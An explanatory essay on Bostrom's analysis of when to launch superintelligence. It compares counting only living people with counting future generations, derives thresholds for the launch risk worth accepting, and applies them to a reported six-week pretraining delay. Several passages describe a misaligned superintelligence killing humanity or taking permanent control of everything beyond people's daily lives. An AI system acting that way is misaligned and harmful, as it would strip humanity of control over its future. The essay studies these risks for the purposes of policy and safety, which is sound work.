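# Counting the Living or Counting Future Generations: How the Choice Changes the Best Timing for Superintelligence

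## Whose welfare counts, and what is at stake in delaying AI

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far outdoes people at nearly every kind of mental work. Writers who expect someone to build it disagree about how soon that should happen. A later launch would give researchers more time to learn how to control the system, which would lower the risk that it kills everyone. But people would go on dying of disease and old age in the meantime, including some whom an earlier launch might have saved.

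The best time to launch superintelligence depends partly on facts that nobody knows well, such as how dangerous a launch would be today and how quickly safety research lowers the danger. It also depends on whose welfare counts, which is a moral question. If only people alive today count, the deaths during a delay matter a great deal, and it can be worth taking a fairly high risk to shorten it. If future generations count as well, extinction would be so much worse that even a small reduction in its probability usually justifies a long wait.

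The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written on both sides of this question. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill him. Without it, his risk of dying on any one day is small, but he will probably be dead after some months. If he waits, a better surgeon may become available, or his heart may fail first. Bostrom offers this comparison in place of Russian roulette, to which other writers had likened building superintelligence. A person who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas people keep dying every day without superintelligence.

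The surgery comparison fits less well on consent, because the patient risks his own life and can refuse, while a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would have said no. When a reader raised a similar objection online, Bostrom replied that one can work out how a choice would affect different people's interests without first settling who should make it.

### Launch, extinction and existential catastrophe

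In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Bostrom, Fitch used a working definition of superintelligence as any intellect that greatly surpasses humans in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom chose not to define the threshold more precisely in his 2026 paper, saying that his argument does not depend on it.

Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as one event on one date. The launch risk is the probability that a launch on a given date kills everyone. Companies could instead deploy superintelligence in steps and work it gradually into the economy, but Bostrom expects the lessons of the simple version to carry over to messier ones. That seems right for the general direction of the trade-offs but is less clear for exact dates, since a gradual rollout might let people enjoy some of the new medicine before they had run all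 of the risk.

Extinction here means the death of every human. Existential catastrophe is a wider term. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The research organisation Forethought uses "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value this century.

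An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Suppose that a superintelligence with goals its makers never intended left eight billion people alive and comfortable, but took permanent control of everything beyond their daily lives. Humanity would lose most of what it might have become, and a count of deaths would not reflect that loss. Human extinction without existential catastrophe is also possible, at least in theory, because Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than humans specifically. Machines might kill every human and then build a civilisation as valuable as the one humans would have built.

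Whose welfare counts affects the best timing because it determines which outcomes to worry about. Someone who counts only the living fears a bad launch mainly because it would kill people alive today, while someone who counts future people must worry about any outcome that would damage the long-term future, even if everyone alive today survives.

### Three ways of counting

On the impersonal view, the welfare of anyone who might come to exist counts. A happy life adds the same value to the world whether or not the person who lives it already exists.

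On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote the view's slogan in 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On this view, creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement, because if she had never existed, no one would have missed out.

The existing-people count is one reading of the person-affecting view, and the easiest to calculate with. It sums only the gains and losses of people alive when the decision is made.

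A small example separates the three. A village clinic has money for one treatment only:

- An operation would give a woman of 70 another 10 good years.
- A drug would protect a child already conceived, who will be born in any case, and would add 30 good years to the child's life.
- Fertility treatment would let a couple have a child with 80 good years ahead, who would otherwise never exist. (Suppose that the couple themselves would be equally happy without one.)

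On the impersonal view the clinic should pay for the fertility treatment, since 80 good years are more than 30 or 10. On a person-affecting view the fertility treatment drops out, because nobody is worse off if the couple stay childless. The drug is then the best choice: the unborn child will exist whatever the clinic does, and will be better or worse off for it. On the existing-people count the clinic should operate on the woman of 70, because she is the only one of the three patients who is already a person. (That last step treats a fetus as not yet a person, as Bostrom did in 2003.)

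For a decision as large as when to launch superintelligence, the person-affecting view and the existing-people count often give much more similar results than they do in the village. This is because, as Bostrom argued in the same paper, a choice that changes the whole future also changes which children people conceive, so there are hardly any future individuals who would be better off with one date than with another. This reasoning does not hold on every person-affecting view. In 2026 Bostrom used "person-affecting" to mean concern for the interests of existing people, so his results there are for the existing-people count.

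### How many people die, and how long they might live

Bostrom puts the number of deaths in the world at 170,000 a day, which is close to demographers' figures. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) gives 63 million deaths for 2025 in a world of about 8.2 billion people, or roughly 172,600 a day. For 2026, *All countries*, a table from the French institute for demographic studies (INED), lists 8.30 billion people and 7.7 annual deaths per 1,000 people, which comes to about 64 million deaths a year, or 175,000 a day.

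These numbers all derive from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* of 2024, so they cannot be used to check one another. The figures from 2024 onwards are projections. Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) lists the next update for July 2027. An error of a few per cent would not change the argument about timing.

Bostrom estimates that an average living person has 40 years left. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds. The method is rough and probably gives too low a figure, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood, which a 30-year-old has already survived.

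The figure on the other side of the comparison is 1,400 years, and it comes from a thought experiment about ageing. In rich countries a healthy person between 20 and 25 has a chance of about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent of dying in any one year. Suppose that superintelligent medicine held everybody at that level for good, so that a person of 300 was no likelier to die next year than a person of 20. When the yearly chance of an event never changes, the average wait for it is one divided by that chance. (A die shows a six one time in six, so a six takes six throws on average.) With a yearly chance of death of 0.07 per cent, or 0.0007, the average remaining life is

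1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,429 years,

which Bostrom rounds to 1,400. The two ends of his range would give 2,000 years and 1,250. The average also hides a wide spread, since half the population would be dead after about 990 years while a few people would live for many thousands.

The same division gives the wrong answer for today's world, where 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people a year would imply an average of 130 years. It works only if the risk of death stays constant, and the real risk climbs steeply with age. The world's death rate is this low because so many people are young.

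Even if everyone had a 20-year-old's risk of dying, 0.07 per cent a year, nearly 6 million people in a population of 8.3 billion would still die each year. So on these assumptions, launching successfully a year earlier would save about 58 million lives, rather than the full 64 million.

### The medical promise is an assumption

Nobody has shown that superintelligence would halt ageing. Bostrom describes what it might do, such as regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, or killing every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. He does not try to prove that these treatments would arrive or to establish how soon. He assumes they would and works out what would follow.

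Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative. Most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes, such as accidents, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those too. The figure also leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying a person's mind onto a computer and keeping backups. But it is conservative only if we assume that medicine can stop ageing. If it can't, the gain might be closer to 20 years, a case he also works through.

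The basic calculation assumes that mortality drops at the moment of launch. But new medicines need long trials and then more time to reach most of the world, as Bostrom notes when discussing the AI systems that will come just before superintelligence. A treatment for ageing might also come from weaker AI or ordinary medical research. Fewer people would then die during a delay, so waiting would do less harm.

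### Too late and too early

People who fear delay worry most that superintelligence will come too late, or never, and that everyone now alive will die. These deaths would come one by one over the next century or so, from the usual causes, and in most families the children and grandchildren would outlive their elders. For people who fear haste, the worst case is that superintelligence comes too early and everyone dies at about the same time, leaving no descendants.

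Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The reply is partly fair, but the two sentences differ in whom they affect. Bostrom's refers to the people alive now, while the deaths in the book's title would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who counts only the living can therefore compare how many years of life each outcome would take from the same eight billion people. On the impersonal view, the comparison is between the deaths of everyone now alive and those deaths plus the loss of all later generations.

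Neither launching superintelligence too late nor launching it too early is certain to cause the harm feared from it. People who die before a late launch lose out only if the medicine would have worked. Bostrom also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence, launched too early, would kill all humans, and he uses "probability of doom" to mean the probability that it does.

### A short history of the debate

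In 2003 Bostrom argued from an impersonal view that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, should care far more about making technological progress safe than about making it fast, because the future it could open up is so large. In a short section of the same paper, he considered utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view. He thought they should put more emphasis on speed, and should weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe destroys the species. The 2026 paper centres on the same trade-off and adds the arithmetic.

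His book *Superintelligence* (2014) had much the same balance. Its closing sentence presented reducing existential risk as the principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective", and a brief passage in chapter 14 noted that the person-affecting perspective favours speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, qualified that passage by adding that once there is a reasonable chance that many living people will get very long lives, they have a great deal to lose in a catastrophe, so even someone who counts only the living should be careful about trading safety for speed. This explains why counting only the living does not automatically favour developing AI as fast as possible.

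Bostrom writes that most of the work on timing in the following years took the impersonal view. In 2026 he instead calculated launch dates for existing people alone. He had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but left it out because of length and warned that he might never get to it. He also wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Some readers took *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a sign that Bostrom had changed his mind. In the discussion under the forum version, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more complicated view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where rival moral theories each hold some seats.

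One critic in the same discussion thought this was still too generous to the stance. The critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. That is somewhat overstated, because counting only existing people still includes the years they could lose, so a slim enough chance would not have been worth taking. But the worry holds for better chances, because people who would have lived later are given no weight.

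## How large each worst case is when the count changes

Someone who counts only the living can work out the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking. Bostrom begins with the simplest version of the choice, in which people either launch superintelligence today or never launch it.

### Launch now or never

If nobody ever launches superintelligence, the average living person has 40 years left. A launch today would kill everyone with probability x, and would otherwise give people 1,400 years on average. Their life expectancy with a launch is therefore (1 − x) · 1,400 years, and launching raises it when

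(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below 0.971, or about 97 per cent.

The threshold is this high because Bostrom assumes that success would make people's remaining lives 35 times as long. A 1-in-35 chance of living another 1,400 years gives the same average as a certain 40 years. At a launch risk of 10 per cent, which some writers call irresponsible, people would live another 1,260 years on average. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, regard disaster as almost certain. If they put the risk above 97 per cent, they could oppose a launch today without counting future generations.

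Bostrom also gives a general formula, which allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before a launch and m1 the yearly chance after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. Average remaining life is again one divided by the yearly chance, so quality-adjusted life expectancy is q0/m0 without a launch and (1 − x) · q1/m1 with one. Launching is better when

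x < 1 − (q0 · m1) / (q1 · m0).

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1,400 and equal quality, the formula again gives 97 per cent. Real people do not face the same 1-in-40 risk of death every year, but this does not change the result, because the choice between now and never depends only on the two averages.

The result is much more sensitive to what medicine achieves. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The table applies the formula to this case and two others.

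| Average remaining life after success | Same quality of life | Life twice as good | Same quality, but extra years worth less and less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 26% |
| 80 years | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% | 93% |

The last column drops the assumption that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them at once on tails. This flip corresponds to the 80-year row, where simple averaging makes it an even bet. He allows for this reluctance with a curve on which the worth of a life grows as its length to the power of 0.74, a value typical of health economics research. The curve lowers the threshold for 1,400 years only slightly, to 93 per cent. The threshold would be much lower for someone who saw almost no value in living past a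 normal old age.

None of this makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. Bostrom told a reader online that it could be highly misleading to say so, because the model shows only that life expectancy would rise and ignores, among other things, how the gains and losses are distributed. (The reader had objected that the same arithmetic would approve of killing 97 per cent of people for certain to extend the lives of the rest.)

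The model also has no outcome worse than death. A commenter on Bostrom's paper considered this a serious gap because a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Medicine that could give people 1,400 good years could also keep them alive that long in terrible conditions. If each of those years were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the average person would be 1,440 years worse off than without superintelligence, which is 36 times the loss from extinction. Even a small chance of this would lower the threshold considerably. It also makes Bostrom's point that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone less reassuring, because the survivors might live terrible lives.

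### Losses per living person

How bad each worst case is depends on the baseline. If the baseline is life as it is, the average living person would lose 40 years if humanity went extinct today and nothing if superintelligence were never launched. If the baseline is a successful launch, they would lose 1,400 years from extinction and 1,360 from never launching.

On Bostrom's assumptions, never getting superintelligence is 97 per cent as bad for people alive now as dying at once, when both are compared with success. This matches the earlier figure for the highest risk worth taking, because that risk always equals the loss from never launching divided by the loss from extinction, both measured against success.

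Counting future generations would add to these losses. If humanity lasted another million years at its present size, future people would together live about a million years for each person alive today. The million is only an illustration, and a different number would change the figures but not the pattern.

It also matters whether superintelligence would make the future bigger. In the table below, the second column of figures applies if future people would have the same million years with or without it, and the third applies if success would raise their total to ten million years.

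| Loss in years of life, per person alive today | Only the living count | Future people count, and superintelligence does not enlarge the future | Future people count, and superintelligence makes the future ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction now, compared with never launching | 40 | 1,000,040 | 1,000,040 |
| Never launching, compared with success | 1,360 | 1,360 | 9,001,360 |
| Extinction now, compared with success | 1,400 | 1,001,400 | 10,001,400 |
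| Highest launch risk worth taking, if the alternative is never | 97% | 0.14% | 90% |

Counting future people makes extinction about 25,000 times as bad, compared with life as it is. If superintelligence would not enlarge the future, launching still benefits only the living, and the highest risk worth taking falls from 97 per cent to about 1 in 740. But if it would make the future ten times larger, the highest risk worth taking rises back to 90 per cent, because humanity would lose nine tenths of its possible future by never launching.

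Whether someone who cares about future generations should oppose superintelligence depends on how well humanity would do without it. Bostrom expects other powerful technologies to pose a growing risk of destroying the world, and superintelligence might help control them. If he is right, a world that never launched superintelligence might last far less than a million years. But people might find safer ways to control those dangers, and then they would give up less by going without superintelligence.

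Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the one-off danger of a launch against the dangers that build up while humanity waits. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, and the table shows a difference in the same direction.

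### A long delay and a permanent ban

The 90 per cent figure applies only if the alternative is to give up superintelligence permanently. The figure for a temporary delay is different, and how different depends on whether we count only people alive now or future generations as well.

If governments banned superintelligence for 100 years, nearly everyone alive today would be dead before it could be launched. For someone who counts only the living, the ban would be about as bad as a permanent one, because each person would lose close to the full 1,360 years. For someone who counts future people, the ban would take up only a ten-thousandth of a million-year future. Even if superintelligence would make that future ten times larger, cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.02 percentage points would make up for the whole century of delay, including the losses of everyone now alive.

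Extinction therefore outweighs a delay far more clearly than it outweighs a permanent ban. Few people defend a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait.

A temporary ban might still become permanent by accident. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on one of Bostrom's interviews, reports that he thought it unlikely but possible that people would overreact to the danger and never build advanced AI, which he said would be a tragedy. In his 2026 paper, he compares the problem to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When a launch date arrives, the people in charge may always have some reason to wait a little longer. He considers this most worrying under a tightly enforced international prohibition, because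 no country would be left where development could continue.

In the table, a permanent ban is 90 per cent as bad as extinction if superintelligence would make the future ten times larger. A pause with a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent would then have to cut the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. If superintelligence would not enlarge the future, a cut of 0.0014 percentage points would be enough. Both figures assume that the ban would last for ever. This is a strong assumption, because any later generation could repeal it, whereas extinction is irreversible.

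### Worst outcomes and regrets

A very cautious person might choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, rather than comparing averages. If only the living count, the worst outcome of launching is that everyone loses the 40 years they had, while never launching lets them keep those years, so the cautious person would never launch. Someone else might minimize their largest possible regret, meaning the difference between what they got and what the best choice would have given them. That person would launch, because the regret is 40 years if a launch causes extinction and 1,360 years if they refuse a launch that would have worked. Anyone who goes by averages would also launch if they put the risk of extinction below 97 per cent.

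The worst outcome and the largest regret don't depend on probability, so both are poor guides here. The cautious person would refuse a launch with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, and the person who fears regret would go ahead even if the risk were 99 per cent. Counting future people raises the regret from a fatal launch to about a million years, far more than the 1,360 years of regret from not launching. The person who fears regret would then refuse, unless superintelligence would make the future much larger.

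### Anthropic's six-week delay

Real decisions about AI usually concern weeks or months. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data.) Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He added that no incident had prompted the delay.

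Suppose first that the delay postpones superintelligent medicine by the same six weeks. At INED's rate of about 175,000 deaths a day, about 7.35 million people would die in that time, or 0.09 per cent of the 8.3 billion alive. Each would lose the same 1,400 years as each person killed in an extinction, so we can compare the two by counting lives. If only the living count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 1,100.

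Missing a launch by six weeks is as bad for a person as missing it by a century, because a cure that comes after their death is of no use to them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The break-even figure is slightly too high, because the people who die during the delay might have died in the launch. If the launch risk is 20 per cent, they lose only an 80 per cent chance of a long life, and the figure drops to 0.07 points. If the new medicine gave everyone only another 20 years, the figure would drop further, to about 0.024. Each person who died during the delay would miss those 20 years, while in an extinction the average person would lose the 60 years they would have lived after a successful launch.

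A larger correction comes from how little the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect and found a median postponement of two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but the number of deaths still falls from 7 million to about half a million or less, and the break-even reduction falls to about 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 19,000.

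The same method works for other proposals. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable. It estimates that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

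| Measure | Estimated postponement | Deaths in that time | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even, if only the living count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay, as Lifland reports it | 2 to 3 days | 0.35 to 0.5 million | 0.005 points |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with research | 37 days | 6 million | 0.08 points |
| Six-week delay, day for day | 42 days | 7 million | 0.09 points |
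| 60-day wait before each new model helps with research | 126 days | 22 million | 0.27 points |
| 15 per cent limit on computing power | 1 year | 64 million | 0.77 points |

The estimates of postponement all come from one group or its model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The last column uses the world's present death rate. Its figures would be about three times as high with the constant 1-in-40 yearly risk of death that Bostrom uses in his timing models.

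Nobody has measured how much safer six weeks of extra work makes a launch. Suppose, as a rough comparison, that the risk is 20 per cent and that ten years of steady work would remove it. Six weeks would then remove about 0.23 percentage points, which is more than the 0.09 needed even if the delay postpones the benefits day for day. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence and thinks it would take many. If removing the same risk took 50 years, six weeks would remove only about 0.05 points. That would be too little if the delay postpones the benefits day for day, but easily enough if it postpones them by only two or three days.

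Another company might launch first whatever Anthropic does, since the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. In that case the delay might cause no extra deaths, but it would also do little to make the first launch safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, an online post about the announcement, asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. If so, the delay had very little effect on deaths or safety.

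If future people count, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk justifies a delay. Assuming the future holds a million years of life for each person alive today, and superintelligence would not make that future larger, a full six-week postponement would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 800,000.

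## The best launch date when only living people count

A six-week delay is worthwhile for the living if it makes the launch safe enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The same test applies to each further six weeks, and the best time to launch is when another delay would lose more than it gained. Bostrom turns this reasoning into a formula for the best launch date.

### The basic formula

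He again sets the yearly chance of dying at m0, or 1 in 40, before a launch and at m1, or 1 in 1,400, after a successful one, ignoring the way real people's risk rises with age. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p0. While the launch waits, safety research lowers that probability at a continuous yearly rate r, so a launch after t years carries a risk of p0·e^(−r·t). The average person alive today can then expect to live for another

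E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t)·(1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

years.

The first term counts the years before the launch. It is zero for a launch today and approaches 40 for a launch in the distant future, because a person who never sees superintelligence has 40 years left on average. The second term counts the years after the launch. A person lives to see the launch with probability e^(−m0·t) and then survives it with probability 1 − p0·e^(−r·t). If they survive, they live another 1/m1, or 1,400, years on average.

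Suppose that a launch today would carry a risk of 50 per cent, and that research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year. The risk would be 47.5 per cent after one year and about 45 per cent after two. In the formula, this makes r = −ln(0.95), or 0.0513. Launching today would give people 700 more years on average. Waiting 20 years would reduce the risk to 18 per cent and raise the average to 713 years, even though 39 per cent of people would die before the launch.

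Some date in between does better than either. The best date depends on what people gain and lose by waiting one more year. When the launch risk is 50 per cent, a year of research lowers it by about 2.5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 per cent of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the average person's chance of a 1,400-year life falls by only 1.25 points. People also get to live the extra year, which is worth as much as another 0.07 points. The gain is about twice the loss, so waiting is better.

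As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, and the people who die in the meantime lose a better chance of a long life. The gain and the loss are equal when

r·P + m1 = m0·(1 − P),

where P is the launch risk at that moment. Solving for P gives the risk threshold:

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the same result. In the example P* is 0.0243/0.0763, or about 32 per cent. The time it takes for the risk to fall that far is

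t* = (1/r)·ln(p0/P*),

which comes to 8.8 years. People would then live another 774 years on average, 74 more than if they launched today. If the risk is already at or below the threshold, they should launch at once.

If only living people count, the best plan in this example is to launch once the chance of killing everyone has fallen to 32 per cent. The starting risk, p0, does not appear in the formula for this threshold, P*, so it affects only how long people wait. If a launch today carried a risk of 80 per cent, they would wait 18 years, and if it carried a risk of 20 per cent, which is already below the threshold, they would not wait at all.

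The exact launch date makes little difference to the living. A launch after 5 years would give them 762 years on average, and a launch after 13 years would give them 763. Each is four years from the best date and loses them less than 2 per cent. But the launch risk falls from 39 per cent at 5 years to 26 per cent at 13.

### Slow and fast safety progress

The table keeps the starting risk at 50 per cent and varies the speed of safety research.

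| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk threshold | Best wait | Average remaining years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 700 |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 774 |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 910 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1,231 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 1,330 |

When research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, a year of waiting makes the launch half a percentage point safer but loses 1.25 points through ordinary deaths. Waiting a century would cut the risk to 18 per cent, but by then 92 per cent of the people being counted would be dead.

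When research is fast, it is worth waiting for a much safer launch, and the wait is short because the risk falls quickly. The wait is longest when research moves at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when research removes 7 or 8 per cent of the risk each year. If research removes less than about 2.3 per cent a year, launching immediately is best.

The best wait can be much longer when the starting risk is extreme. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and research removes only 0.1 per cent of it each year, Bostrom calculates that the best wait is 58 years. If research made no progress, people facing a 99 per cent risk should never launch, because the highest risk worth accepting is 97 per cent even when the only alternative is never launching.

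Nobody knows the true rate of safety progress, and a mistake about it would affect the risk people take more than the date they choose. The wait is almost the same whether progress is 5 or 10 per cent a year, but the launch risk is 32 per cent at the slower rate and 19 per cent at the faster one.

One entry in Bostrom's table of waits is wrong. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4 years. The 14.3 figure is correct for a starting risk of 80 per cent. The working paper on Bostrom's website (version 1.0, first published in February 2026) also has a wrong sign in one step of an appendix, though the appendix's final formula is right.

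### Caring less about later years

The basic formula gives a year of life the same value whenever someone lives it. Many people care less about the distant future than the near future, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, ρ. This rate represents only impatience, because m0 and m1 already account for the chance that a person will die before they can enjoy a later benefit.

With discounting, the threshold becomes

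P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

A discount rate of 3 per cent lowers the threshold in the example from 32 to 23 per cent and lengthens the wait from 8.8 to 15.3 years. The wait is about 12 years at a rate of 1.5 per cent and about 19 years at 5 per cent.

The wait grows because discounting removes most of the value of a very long life. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for a twentieth of a year today. At that rate, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. Success would therefore make people's remaining lives less than twice as valuable, compared with 35 times as valuable without discounting, so they have less reason to risk the lives they already have.

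If safety progress is also very slow, the formula can produce waits too long to make sense for people alive today. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, progress of 0.1 per cent a year and a 3 per cent discount rate, Bostrom's table gives a wait of 142 years. Fewer than 3 per cent of today's people would still be alive by then, so for nearly everyone such a wait is the same as never launching.

### A better life after the launch

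Superintelligence might make life better as well as longer. Let q0 and q1 again be the quality of life before and after a successful launch. The value of a life without any launch is A = q0/(m0 + ρ), and the value of a life after a successful launch is C = q1/(m1 + ρ). Bostrom's threshold, slightly rearranged, is

P* = (1 − A/C)·(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r).

If life after the launch is twice as good and the discount rate is 3 per cent, the threshold in the example rises from 23 to 37 per cent, and the wait shrinks from 15.3 years to 5.7. Without discounting, the same improvement shortens the wait by only about three months, because a 1,400-year life is already so valuable that doubling its quality hardly changes the comparison.

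This effect is limited because A/C cannot fall below zero, however good life becomes. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the threshold in the example therefore cannot go above 52 per cent. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, people would wait about 15 years if life after the launch were twice as good, 9.6 years if it were ten times as good, and still 8.5 years if it were a million times as good. A better future makes dying in the launch worse as well as dying before it, so once the future is good enough, the best launch date depends only on the chance of reaching that future.

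A better quality of life can also reverse the effect of impatience. In the example, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the wait from 8.8 to 15.3 years if quality of life stays the same. If life becomes twice as good, the same rate shortens the wait from 8.5 to 5.7 years, because impatient people don't want to put off the improvement.

### When extra years are worth less and less

Bostrom's last refinement of the basic formula is a curve on which each extra year of life adds a little less value than the one before. If x is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years, the worth of that total is

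u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1−γ).

He sets the curvature γ at 0.26, based on health economics studies that put it between about 0.15 and 0.35. The threshold no longer has a simple formula, so he finds the best date numerically. The wait in the example becomes about 9 years.

| Version of the model | Launch risk at the best date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 32% | 8.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 23% | 15.3 years |
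| With life twice as good as well | 37% | 5.7 years |
| With a curvature of 0.26 as well | 31% | About 9 years |

The last row is almost the same as the first only because the refinements cancel out at these values. Curvature lengthens the wait because it gives more value to the ordinary years that people are sure of having before a launch that might kill them. Bostrom also tried an exponential curve instead, and the waits were similar.

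His calculation probably overstates this effect. It applies the curve only after averaging over everyone's chance of dying before the launch, so people in the model are averse to the risk of launching but not to the risk of dying while they wait. Someone averse to both risks would have less reason to delay.

### Building the system quickly, then pausing

All these versions assume that research progresses at a steady rate and that someone could launch superintelligence today, but nobody has a system ready to launch. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into phase 1, which lasts until the system exists, and phase 2, a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects research to go much faster at the start of phase 2, since researchers could study the actual system in confinement, modify it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Progress would slow once they had made the easiest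 improvements.

He gives phase 2 four stages:

- In the first 0.3 years, or 3.6 months, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year.
- Over the next year, it lowers the risk by 25 per cent.
- For five years after that, progress continues at 5 or 10 per cent a year.
- From then on, it is 2 per cent a year.

The first stage removes 30 per cent of the risk in under four months, and the first two together remove nearly half. Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate the idea and did not estimate them from data.

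Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today, the system will exist in five years, and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. The risk would be 39 per cent when the system first exists, 27 per cent after the first stage of the pause and 20 per cent after the second. With discounting, better quality of life and curvature all included, Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts 1.3 years, so the launch would come at the end of the second stage.

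The earlier formula helps to explain why the pause ends there, because the threshold for acceptable risk depends on how fast the risk is falling. If we leave out curvature, the threshold is about 12 per cent during the second stage and 37 per cent during the third. A risk of 20 per cent is therefore too high in the second stage, when a few more months of research would lower it a lot, but acceptable in the third, when progress is slower. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years because research slows at those points.

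Bostrom then asks what would happen if people could also shorten phase 1. In the same example, they should skip all five years of it, if possible, and still pause for 1.3 years. They would launch five years earlier and accept a risk of 26 per cent instead of 20. But if today's risk were 80 per cent, they should use all five years of phase 1 and then pause for 2.2 years.

He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should build the system quickly and then be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely, because a month of extra work is likely to improve safety most at that stage.

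The advice to hurry depends on how likely the pause is. If developers skipped phase 1 and then launched without a pause, the risk in the example would be 50 per cent. Bostrom notes that the leading company is currently only a few months ahead. That might be long enough for the first stage of the pause, which would cut the risk to 35 per cent, but not for the second. His model also assumes that the burst of progress would remove the same share of the risk regardless of how much preparation came before it. If researchers needed the years of phase 1 to develop the tools they would use in the pause, hurrying would be more dangerous than the model implies.

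### Testing before the launch

In the models so far, people know how high the risk is. Bostrom drops this assumption in a further model, where the risk when the system first exists is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time they lower the risk by another fifth. The system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so a system with a 10 per cent risk passes nine times out of ten.

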